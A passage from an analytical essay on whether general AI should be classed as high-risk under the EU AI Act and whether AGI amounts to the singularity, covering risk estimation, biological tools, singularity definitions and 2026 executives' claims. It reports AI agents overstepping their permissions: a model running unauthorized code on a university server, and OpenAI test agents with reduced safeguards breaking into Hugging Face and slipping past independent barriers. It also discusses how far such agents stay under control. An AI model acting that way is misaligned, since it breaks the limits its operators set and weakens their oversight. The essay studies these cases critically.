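Agents are a further problem for the critics, who assume that we can predict what a system will do from its use. Mythos Preview was used for scientific analysis, which sounds harmless, but it ended up running unauthorized code on a university's server. When a system chooses its own intermediate steps, we may be able to predict its behavior better from its permissions than from its assigned task.

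The critics are still right about claim 1, taken literally. A general model that answers questions about recipes and has no tools or internet access poses very little danger. If it can do more when prompted differently, the remaining hazard depends on what else it can do.

### Narrow tools that are more dangerous

Some specialized biological tools look more worrying than a general assistant. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a program designed to make molecules less toxic and got it to make them more toxic. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. General assistants from the large companies are at least designed to refuse dangerous requests.

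These figures measure potential, since many AI-designed proteins don't work when someone makes them, and a person with a toxic design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Researchers have used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus, but that virus infects bacteria.

Claim 1 is that generality is enough for high-risk status, and the objection doesn't refute it, because a dangerous narrow tool shows only that generality isn't *necessary*. But the objection does matter for where a government directs its effort. If inspectors have time to review only one program this month, a toxin-design program may deserve it more than another office assistant.

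General agents can also now operate specialized biological tools, so a user can type a request in ordinary language instead of learning the software. Nobody knows yet how much this helps beginners, but a regulator who tests the agent and the tool separately could miss what they can do together.

### The cost to harmless uses

If generality alone made a system high-risk, the same duties would apply to a small museum's chat guide, built on a general model, as to software that selects job applicants. Yet the worst likely outcome of using the guide is that a visitor gets the wrong date for a painting. Museums would probably decide not to build such guides, and the public would lose them without being any safer.

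Bengio and colleagues warn that very broad restrictions on AI could slow the spread of tools for defending computer systems. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers want that ability, but defenders also want it so that they can repair the software first.

Supporters of claim 1 can reply that the duties should fall once, on the model's developer, instead of on every museum. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and $5 million of safety testing would add only 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million model. But it would be two and a half times the cost of a $2 million model, so a flat duty on all general models would still ruin small developers. The reply works if the duties grow with the model's capability or reach. But then capability or reach determines how strict the rules are, and generality determines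 only who has to consult them.

### No sharp edge

There is no agreed point at which a system becomes general. Bengio and colleagues count some biological models as general-purpose AI because people can adapt them to many tasks within biology. By that standard, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, is in the same category as ChatGPT, although many people would have called AlphaFold 3 a perfect example of a narrow tool.

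Generality is hard to define in law because the number of tasks a system can do depends on how they are counted. "Writing" can be one task or fifty. Legislators can usually set a threshold even when a category has vague boundaries, as they do with the legal age of adulthood, but age is easy to measure. A provider could also split a general assistant into twenty narrowly named products that run on the same model, and claim that none of them is general. A law could prevent this by applying its test of generality to the shared model, which is one reason to attach any duties there.

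### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

The philosopher Federico Faroldi argued in *Risk and artificial general intelligence* (2024) that current definitions of risk are poorly suited to the existential risks people attribute to AGI, and that the AI Act's risk-based framework is inadequate for truly general systems that act as agents. If he is right, "high-risk" may be the wrong label for AGI even if AGI is extremely dangerous.

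The simplest way to combine probability and severity, the two parts of the Act's definition of risk, is to multiply them for each possible outcome and add up the results:

expected harm = (*p*₁ × *s*₁) + (*p*₂ × *s*₂) + ...

A hospital can assess the risk of using software that finds tumours in chest X-rays. If it scans 10,000 people, 100 of them have tumours and the software misses five, the hospital knows that the harmful outcome is a missed tumour and how often it happens. Doctors can estimate how much a late diagnosis harms a patient.

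Estimating the risk from a general agent requires a list of possible outcomes before anyone can assign probabilities, and nobody has a complete list. Each missing outcome adds nothing to the estimate, so the total is too low by an unknown amount.

Severity is easier to judge, at least up to a point. Most people can agree that a false police tip is less serious than a hospital blackout, and a blackout less serious than a pandemic. Extinction is harder to measure. Counting only the people alive today leaves out everyone who would have lived later. But if we call the loss infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, and we can no longer use the formula to distinguish a careful design from a reckless one.

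The probability of an AGI catastrophe cannot be calculated from past cases, because there are none. This does not necessarily rule out an estimate, since engineers estimate the probability of nuclear accidents that have never happened. They draw a *fault tree*, which shows the smaller failures that would have to occur together, and multiply the probabilities of those failures. If a system has three barriers that fail independently, each one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million.

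For AI, the weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Unlike a pipe in a power station, an AI agent may look for a way around a barrier, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and whatever gets it past one may get it past the others. If all three barriers share the same weakness, the chance that all three fail is one in 100 instead of one in a million. The estimate therefore changes by a factor of 10,000 because of one assumption, which nobody can check for a system that doesn't exist yet.

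Experts' probability estimates differ greatly. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think even human extinction is plausible. We would learn more about the experts than about AGI by averaging such opinions.

Faroldi seems right about the total risk of AGI, but his conclusion is less convincing for the individual risks that make it up. Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times and looks for rare abnormal behaviour, so it can estimate how often a given agent oversteps its permissions in a given kind of task. A developer could set a limit on that rate without knowing the probability of extinction.

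Legislators chose the Act's list of high-risk uses by political judgement, without calculating a probability for each item, and they could add AGI in the same way. The more serious problem, and the more persuasive half of Faroldi's case, is that AGI fits poorly with the Act's reliance on intended purpose, because a purpose specifies an agent's goal but not how the agent will pursue it. The duties for models with systemic risk partly fill this gap, since they cover loss of control regardless of what the provider says the model is for.

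### What the early research on AGI risk found

For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three academic databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles about the risks of AGI. They found 136 results, including 39 duplicates. Eleven articles passed the screening, and the researchers found five more in the bibliographies of those articles, for a total of 16.

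Half of the 16 were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, two assessed existing legal or risk-management rules, and one surveyed public opinion. The articles described six kinds of risk:

- an AGI that escapes its owners' control
- unsafe goals, whether people supply them or the AGI develops them
- a race that leads developers to build an unsafe AGI
- poor ethics, morals or values
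- inadequate management by existing laws and institutions
- threats to humanity as a whole

McLean and colleagues did not grade the articles individually, but they bluntly criticized the field. Only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would be used for or what it would be like. The others discussed a generic AGI with no stated abilities, goals or tasks, which makes a proper risk assessment impossible because assessors need to know what a system does. No article dealt specifically with health care or autonomous weapons. One found that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, would leave its users open to unanticipated risks from AGI, a concern similar to Faroldi's.

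The number is small partly because McLean and colleagues excluded books, conference papers and preprints, though they acknowledged that computer scientists publish much of their new work at conferences. Their review also predates ChatGPT. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) started from 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of risk. The two reviews used different rules and covered different systems, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate, but the later one clearly had far more literature to draw on.

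The review has a more serious limitation as evidence for claim 1. McLean and colleagues searched for "artificial superintelligence" and "technological singularity" as well as AGI, and they defined AGI as human-level intelligence *and above*. Some of the dangers they list depend on a system that outwits everyone or improves itself. Claim 1 depends on whether breadth at a human level would be dangerous, and we can't learn that from an article about such a system.

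### Finer measures than generality

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor way to identify the systems that threaten humanity. Several proposals replace generality with more specific criteria.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people should worry about the overlap of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his view, a system that is strong in only one of them is relatively manageable, a system that is strong in two needs more care, and developers should not, for now, build one that is strong in all three.

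This fits the university case well, since Mythos Preview had the breadth of knowledge to cover both science and security, the skill to use it and the autonomy to act on it. But a model's autonomy can change without retraining. Anyone with access to a question-answering model can wrap it in software that lets it plan, use tools and keep working, so a system could move up a tier after its developer had finished the documentation.

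Another option is to regulate by level of autonomy, for example using the scale from tool to independent agent that Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed. Bengio and colleagues describe three features of an agent's surroundings that help make this concrete: how critical the systems it touches are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A company can reduce all three without making the model less capable. For instance, it can let an agent draft payments but not send them.

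Autonomy levels are less useful against misuse, because a person who wants help with a toxin may need only good answers, which a system with almost no autonomy can give. Human approval can also become a formality. An employee who has to approve 400 actions an hour is probably approving them without reviewing each one.

Dangerous-capability thresholds deal with misuse more directly than a test for generality does. The developer decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all work this way, and their biological safeguards of 2025 are examples. Regulators could also apply these thresholds to narrow tools, which a test for generality would miss.

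A threshold helps only with dangers that someone has thought of and can measure. Outside testers who gave some models better supporting software reportedly found more cyber ability than the pre-release tests had. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a remaining risk is acceptable.

The proposals disagree about quite ordinary cases:

| Basis for strict rules | Capable chat assistant without tools | Toxin-design program | Broad, capable agent with internet access |
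|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone | Strict | Exempt | Strict |
| Aguirre's overlap | Middle tier | Lower tier | Strictest |
| Level of autonomy | Light | Light | Strict |
| Dangerous capabilities | Depends on tests | Strict | Depends on tests |

Only the capability thresholds cover the toxin program, and they are probably the best basis for deciding which safeguards a system needs. Generality still matters because testers have to look for more kinds of danger in a broader system.

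Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needs to build a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which people get very broad abilities from large collections of narrower AI services. To develop a drug, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict side effects, while people decide what to try. Some services would create new ones, so the collection could keep expanding. Each service would have a bounded task that someone could test, and none would need a long-term goal.

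Replacing a general assistant with a collection of separate services would restore much of what regulators lose with the assistant. But customers often want the whole job done, and a company can connect the services with a program that chooses the next step and passes the results along. The collection then starts to behave like the single agent it was meant to replace. Errors can also spread from one service to the next, as Bengio and colleagues point out for systems made of several agents.

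The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of separate agents can coordinate in ways their developer didn't plan. It isn't a fair test of Drexler's idea, because the agents were all broad rather than limited to narrow, bounded services. But it suggests that inspecting each service separately would not be enough. Someone would also have to inspect the connections between services and decide who is responsible for a collection whose parts come from a dozen companies.

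## What "the singularity" means

Claim 2, that AGI is the singularity, depends on the meaning of "singularity", a word people use in at least five ways. Some of these meanings are compatible and others contradict each other. Most of the company heads who used the word in 2026 did not define it.

### Von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann may have been the first person to apply the word "singularity" to human history. In a 1958 tribute, his friend Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation they had about how technology kept speeding up, as if approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) treats this as the canonical definition. But the remark was about technology in general, and Vinge later observed that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind rather than superhuman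 intelligence. A revolution in genetic engineering could therefore count as a singularity even if no computer ever became intelligent.

Vinge made superhuman intelligence the cause. His 1993 essay lists four ways it might come about:

- a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people
- a large network that, together with its users, becomes a superhuman intelligence
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
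- biological improvements to the human brain

For Vinge, any of these would be a singularity because our ways of predicting the future would stop working. We could know what a much more intelligent being will do only if we were about as intelligent ourselves. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, so some things may still be predictable. Vinge also expected the change to be sudden. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes his view that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

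Kurzweil argues from long historical trends that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so measures such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially or faster. For him, the singularity is the period when people merge with the machines they have made and, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him, "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". In some of Vinge's scenarios, by contrast, people only watch. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil, who advises a company that makes brain-computer interfaces, calls AI "a way of us expanding who we are". In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes to a brain, the person who remains may not be the one who started. If she is right, some people who tried to merge with machines would die without anybody noticing.

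Sources disagree about where the metaphor comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces it to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often by going to infinity, while Eden traces it to black holes. Both have support. "Essential singularity", the phrase Ulam reported, is a technical term for a point near which a function behaves wildly, but in a 1983 magazine column Vinge compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. The mathematical metaphor is about how fast something grows, whereas the black-hole metaphor is about what an observer can see, since nothing that happens inside the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, is visible from outside.

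### Which meanings are compatible

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest claim and a bold one.

| School | Modest claim | Bold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology helps to create more technology, so progress speeds up | The trends are regular enough to date future inventions |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will produce minds more intelligent than ours | Nobody can predict what happens after that |
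| Intelligence explosion (Good) | More intelligent minds can create still more intelligent ones | This feedback runs away until it meets physical limits |

The three modest claims are compatible, but the bold ones conflict. If Kurzweil extends a curve of computing power to the end of the century, he is claiming to know something about the world beyond Vinge's horizon. He is also assuming that vastly more intelligent engineers would improve computers along the same curve as human ones, which anyone who believes the runaway version of Good's idea would deny.

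Eden, a computer scientist who had studied these accounts for almost a decade, thought they had more in common. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by mid-century combines *acceleration*, *discontinuity* and *superintelligence*. Acceleration means that some quantity, such as intelligence or economic output, grows faster and faster. Discontinuity means a turning point in history beyond which people cannot predict events. Superintelligence, for Eden, can belong to machines or enhanced humans.

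The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but thinks that, on a cosmic scale, the arrival of superintelligence would be no more important than earlier increases in complexity, such as the evolution of life. Eden therefore counts him as a critic of the singularity, although he shares many of its supporters' expectations.

Eden's formula fits Vinge well but von Neumann less well, because von Neumann's remark doesn't mention superintelligence. Kurzweil's curves are smooth, so any discontinuity must be in what happens to people. Eden also allows the turning point to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a break spread over decades is hard to distinguish from an ordinary period of rapid change.

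He considers it especially harmful that "the singularity" can mean either that artificial minds outgrow us or that we use technology to outgrow our present selves. Writers usually describe the machine version as a threat and the human version as a triumph over disease and ageing. A person who dreads the singularity and one who can't wait for it may therefore disagree only about which event the word refers to.

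### Growth that reaches infinity

The mathematical meaning is the most exact. Let *A* be a level of ability, and suppose that it grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

Here *k* sets the speed and *p* measures how strongly existing ability helps to produce more. If *p* = 1, *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. As *A* rises, that percentage falls if *p* is below 1 and increases if *p* is above 1.

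For any *p* other than 1, dividing by *A*^*p* and integrating gives

*A*^(1−*p*) = *A*₀^(1−*p*) − (*p* − 1)*kt*

where *A*₀ is the starting level. When *p* is above 1, the left side is 1 divided by a power of *A*, so it can reach zero only if *A* becomes infinite. The right side does reach zero, at the date

*t*\* = *A*₀^(1−*p*) / ((*p* − 1)*k*)

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Take *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.1 a year:

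| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The reason is how long each doubling takes. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so *A* becomes enormous but is finite on every date. With *p* = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1 and the one after that 2.9. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

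No physical quantity can do this. After 59 doublings, all the remaining ones would have to happen in less than a second. Real AI needs chips, energy and time to compute, and no signal inside a computer travels faster than light. A coin spinning on a table is a small-scale example. It rattles faster and faster as it settles, and in the simplest equations for its motion the rate of rattling becomes infinite, but a real coin stops.

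We can still learn from the model that a trend cannot continue past a certain date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that such singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

World population is the best-known case. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in the journal Science that it had followed a curve of this kind for centuries, and that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Kendiukhov notes that population left the trend around 1970. Growth could not go on in the same way, as the curve implied, but it slowed more than half a century before the critical date. A finite-time singularity therefore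 gives a latest date for some change, but not the direction of that change.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post by Pedersen, fitted such curves to several measures of AI and got a date in 2034. Pedersen interprets the date in the same way, as the point by which either something qualitatively new happens or growth levels off. One of his measures had only two data points, which a curve of this type can always fit perfectly. The only measure that really bent towards infinity was the number of research papers about "emergence" in AI, which reflects human attention.

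Better data would not easily settle the value of *p*. After five years, the example with *p* = 1 has reached 1.65 and the one with *p* = 1.5 has reached 1.78, a difference of 8 per cent, and nobody can measure AI ability that precisely. A test scored out of 100 can't show a finite-time singularity, so researchers would need an open-ended measure. They would also have to see its doubling time shrink repeatedly, since a single speed-up could have a temporary cause such as a burst of investment.

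### Weak and strong singularity

Kendiukhov uses the mathematics to distinguish a *weak* singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a *strong* one, in which it approaches infinity in a finite time. Journalists sometimes use the weak definition without naming it. For instance, The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* describes the singularity as the moment when AI gets better results than humans can.

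A weak singularity doesn't require acceleration, because machines that improved by the same amount every year would eventually pass a fixed human level. A strong singularity would include a weak one, because anything that grows without limit passes the human level on the way. Kendiukhov's claim that it would also include every other kind of singularity is wrong for Kurzweil's, because machines could improve without limit and never merge with humans.

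Kendiukhov's own model connects the two. While humans are the better engineers, they design the AI, and its ability grows exponentially because human intelligence stays the same. Once AI is better, it designs itself and *p* becomes 2. Kendiukhov measured ability by processor speed, assumed that it doubled every 18 months, and set the human level at 100 times the machines' starting level. Under these assumptions, AI takes ten years to catch up with people, and its ability reaches infinity 2.2 years later.

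The factor of 100 came from comparing a supercomputer's 10^17 operations per second with a median estimate of 10^19 for the brain. Kendiukhov points out that a tenfold error shifts the date by only five years, but the brain estimates ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. If the lowest estimate is right, the supercomputer was already more than 3,000 times as fast as a brain, and the same arithmetic would put the singularity about 15 years before Kendiukhov wrote. He presented the calculation only as an illustration, and it mainly shows that processor speed is a poor measure of the ability to design AI.

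The model no longer reaches infinity if it is changed slightly so that the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of AI's ability. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate grows exponentially, but *A* is finite on every date. Kendiukhov links this case to Kurzweil's estimates of past progress. If that is the right curve, Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. His date marks when computing power reaches a level he chose as important, and the curve does not change in any special way there.

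### The announcements of 2026

Hassabis made his "foothills" remark in May at the end of a speech at Google's developer conference. According to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he and his colleagues had debated whether he should. He explained afterwards that he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". Under that definition, his claim is almost impossible to get wrong, and the singularity is no longer a future event that the present leads up to.

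La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that, elsewhere at the conference, Hassabis said nobody can reliably predict the world after AGI, but that he expects very fast, step-by-step improvement rather than superintelligence appearing on one particular day. He therefore shares Vinge's view that prediction has a limit, but doesn't expect a sudden arrival. Vinge was familiar with this position, as Pesce (2026), who expected a long run-up, recalls that Vinge called him a "Gradualist".

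Musk's full post on 22 July was "We are in the Singularity". Live Science reports that he pointed to AI systems that had broken into other companies' computers and solved open mathematical problems. These are signs of growing ability, and perhaps of poor security, but they don't show that AI is more intelligent than people overall or that each advance is speeding up the next.

ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that Altman made the same announcement three days later, describing it as the moment "we used to talk about at the lunch table". He had been more careful in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) notes that he claimed humanity had already passed the event horizon, but expected the transformation to be gradual. Shivam adds that Altman described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement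 and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code without human help. The essay also forecast what AI would do in 2026 and 2027. These forecasts are odd if the event horizon is supposed to make prediction impossible, unless Altman meant only that it is too late to turn back.

What the three men would have to show depends on the definition:

| Definition | "We are in it" (Musk, Altman) | "We are in the foothills" (Hassabis) |
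|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann: human affairs cannot continue as we know them | Work, government and family life have already changed beyond recognition | Technical change is speeding up and leads towards such a break |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence ends prediction | A superhuman intelligence exists, and forecasts that used to work now fail because of it | Present methods are on course to produce one |
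| Kurzweil: people merge with machines | Many people think far beyond natural human limits by means of machines joined to their minds | Early versions of such links are improving quickly |
| Weak: machines exceed human intelligence | Machines are ahead on an agreed overall measure | The gap on that measure is closing |
| Strong: infinite ability in a finite time | Impossible to show, since no measurement is infinite | Doubling times keep shrinking |
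| Hassabis: the present era | Nothing further | Nothing further |

### The replies

Most of the researchers who answered Altman used self-improvement as the test for the singularity. Asked whether we had reached it, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). He cited Altman's forecast that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a strong reply to Altman in particular because it relies on his own timetable, though AI could reach that point sooner than he predicted.

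TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity had started. They accepted the same test but disagreed about whether it had been met. Steven Boykey Sidley thought the singularity had started because the next version of Claude "will be designed and written by" Claude, with people involved only at the edges. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at Wits University, did not think the test had been met. Sidley's sentence is in the future tense, so by his own standard he was describing something about to happen.

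In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and that current AI does neither. They attribute this definition to Vinge, although he also allowed for a singularity brought about by enhanced humans. They point out that a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from the attack.

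But recursive self-improvement also covers a model that helps to build its successor. Riemer and Peter's better answer is that people still start each training run and select its data, though this answer will get weaker as AI takes over more of that work. Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge raised a different objection, telling Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that programmers have done so for as long as there have been compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a machine. Programmers have worked this way for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

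Riemer and Peter are less consistent about whether AI exceeds human intelligence. They say people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". This is a fair criticism of the weak definition, and GPT-5's mixture of full marks and zeros on the psychometric tests supports it. But if the comparison has no answer, they can't also use it to show that the singularity hasn't arrived. They could drop the comparison and rely on self-improvement alone, since an AI could be excellent at designing AI even if it were hopeless at many things children do.

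They also object, as the economist Ajay Agrawal did, that AI has no goals of its own. Whether it does matters when deciding who is to blame if an agent breaks into a company. But neither von Neumann's definition of the singularity nor Kurzweil's requires machines to have their own goals, and an AI could repeatedly improve itself while pursuing a goal that a person typed in.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then went through several definitions himself. He noted that companies that had cut staff because of AI were hiring again. This is little evidence of whether AI is improving itself, but it is relevant to von Neumann's definition, because human affairs are continuing much as before if firms lay people off and then regret it. On Kurzweil's definition, Marcus observed that people have not merged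 with AI. He also used superhuman ability as a test and, before GPT-6 Astra came out, counted at most two successes for AI on the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage.

Marcus was most confident about control, saying that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off". OpenAI's staff had started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards reduced. The author James Barrat took the same attack as proof that AI had already slipped from our control. TechCentral's account of the timing supports a position between theirs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause only days later. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, but it didn't know it needed to.

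Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, warned that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity". He does see a small-scale version of it in his own field, and told Popular Science that experts can no longer keep up with the latest AI research. That falls well short of Vinge's limit, since one expert may lose track of a field that thousands of researchers can still follow between them. Jensen Huang, despite his announcements of AGI, dismissed the whole discussion of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

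The philosopher Nick Bostrom took Altman's metaphor more seriously. Someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon, and Bostrom thinks the singularity could be like that. If so, life still feeling normal is poor evidence against Altman. But Altman lives in the same world as everyone else, so he couldn't know that he had crossed the horizon either. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's models can't learn continually. The Week quotes him comparing current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

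Feeling that we are at a turning point is no better as evidence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. In the example with *p* = 1, the seven years after any date bring roughly as much growth as all the years before it. People could therefore have felt in both 1996 and 2026 that everything was about to change, even if neither date was special. Seth thinks we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. That may be true of Vinge's version, but it is unlikely to be true of Kurzweil's, because people would presumably notice that they had merged with machines.

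## Whether AGI and the singularity are the same thing

Strictly speaking, AGI can't be the singularity, because AGI is a kind of system and the singularity is an event or a period. The charitable version of claim 2 is that the *arrival* of AGI would be the singularity. People who link the two may mean one of three things:

1. Identity: "the arrival of AGI" and "the singularity" are two names for one event.
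2. Sufficiency: AGI would bring a singularity about, perhaps after a delay.
3. Typical cause: AGI is the likeliest route to a singularity, though it might not lead to one, and something else might.

A thought experiment can show that AGI and the singularity are different things, because one coherent case of either without the other is enough. It can't show that AGI wouldn't be enough to produce a singularity, just as imagining a wine glass that bounces off a stone floor doesn't show that a real one would survive the drop. Whether AGI would be enough depends on how costs, chips and research behave in the real world.

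### Texts that equate them

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, come close to saying that AGI and the singularity are the same thing. Their abstract explains the singularity as "the possibility of achieving a General Artificial Intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human intelligence". But they then give three conditions for a singularity: someone builds an AGI, the AGI is replicated, and its existence becomes known. They think the last two are bound to follow the first, because von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself and nobody could keep such a secret. They are therefore arguing that building an AGI would be enough to bring about a singularity, which does not make the two identical.

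They also calculated a probability from nine abilities, including learning, creativity and initiative. They used seven AI successes, such as AlphaGo's victory at Go, to update the probability of each ability by Bayes' theorem. Abilities without any evidence stayed at 50 per cent. The average of the nine results was 83.4 per cent, which they label the probability "of the Singularity" in their table and the probability of AGI in their conclusions. The calculation doesn't include replication or publicity. Averaging is also a strange choice, because if AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14 per cent.

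The futurist David Wood does something similar in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles*. He first calls the singularity "the anticipated creation of Artificial General Intelligence". A few lines later he defines it as an unprecedented break in history, triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", that lasts a decade at most and has practically unforeseeable outcomes. An AGI only as intelligent as a person would not trigger a singularity under this definition, and a more intelligent one would be the cause of the break rather than the break itself. Wood later asks whether limits on an AGI could prevent it from improving itself far beyond human intelligence, which makes sense as a question only if AGI could exist without a singularity.

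Popular explainers switch between the readings. Live Science reports that people view AGI as the "primary catalyst" of the singularity, which is the third reading. Two sentences later, it describes the emergence of AGI as the point at which a system could recursively improve itself. The article later says Altman and Musk suggested that we have passed the point of no return "on the path to AGI", although they had announced the singularity.

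In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis distinguished "the technology which is AGI" from the new human era around its arrival, and he used "singularity" for the era. Coverage in gentic news (*Hassabis*) was less careful, reporting that he had "equated" AGI around 2030 with the singularity.

Other people clearly don't use the terms as synonyms. Jensen Huang has announced AGI twice and dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", which would be a contradiction if they were the same thing. Max More, a transhumanist writer, thinks it important to discuss whether we should expect an intelligence explosion once we have AGI, which would need no discussion if the terms were synonyms.

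### A human-level system that costs too much

Suppose a company builds a system that does any desk job as well and as fast as a competent professional. It costs $400 an hour to run, while the professional costs $80. A hospital might rent it overnight when no radiologist is available, but a bank wouldn't replace its accountants with it.

The company could put 1,000 copies to work on AI research. At 2,000 hours each, a year's work would cost $800 million, while 1,000 human researchers could do roughly the same work for $160 million. Progress would still depend on how many researchers someone could afford.

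This system would be an AGI by the definitions based on human performance or mental abilities, which don't mention price. It would not count as "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers, because that requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. It also would not be a singularity in any of the usual senses, since neither human affairs nor the pace of invention would change much.

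The price would probably fall, and both the system and the human engineers could work on reducing it. But the singularity, if there was one, would come only after the price fell. The AGI would already have existed for months or years by then, so the two can't be the same thing.

### Millions of cheap systems and too few chips

If the price fell to $1 an hour and companies ran millions of copies, intellectual work would suddenly become abundant, even though each copy would still be no better than a good professional. The supply of chips and laboratories would still be limited.

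In an interview on Versolexis, Hassabis calls computing power the big bottleneck, partly because new ideas that haven't been tested at a reasonable scale may fail in the main system. Companies also need the same chips to serve their customers. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes data centres competing for semiconductors, memory and energy, and a current shortage of memory chips.

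Suppose a new model takes twelve months to develop, four for thinking and programming and eight for experiments and training runs on the available chips. If the cheap systems cut the four months to almost nothing, development still takes about eight months, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. Running a thousand times as many systems would not shorten those eight months. Outside computing, delays can be even harder to avoid. For example, a trial testing whether a drug stops a cancer from returning within five years takes at least five years.

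A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* makes the same point in mathematical language, arguing that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. We can try this on the growth equation with *p* = 1.5, in which ability reached infinity after 20 years. Subtract a small drag that grows faster than the growth term:

d*A*/d*t* = 0.1*A*^1.5 − 0.001*A*²

At the start, when *A* = 1, the drag cancels only 1 per cent of the growth. That share rises with *A*, and growth falls to zero as *A* approaches 10,000. *A* therefore never becomes infinite, but a ten-thousandfold increase in ability could still be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

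In our example nothing increases ten-thousandfold, so there is AGI without an intelligence explosion or an unpredictable superhuman mind. Von Neumann's definition is harder to apply. Millions of office workers competing with software that costs $1 an hour might well feel that human affairs couldn't continue as before. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and workers have to decide when to trust the systems.

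The systems could also try to ease the bottleneck by designing experiments that need fewer chips or by helping to build more chip factories. The thought experiment leaves open whether that would be enough.

### An AI researcher that is bad at other jobs

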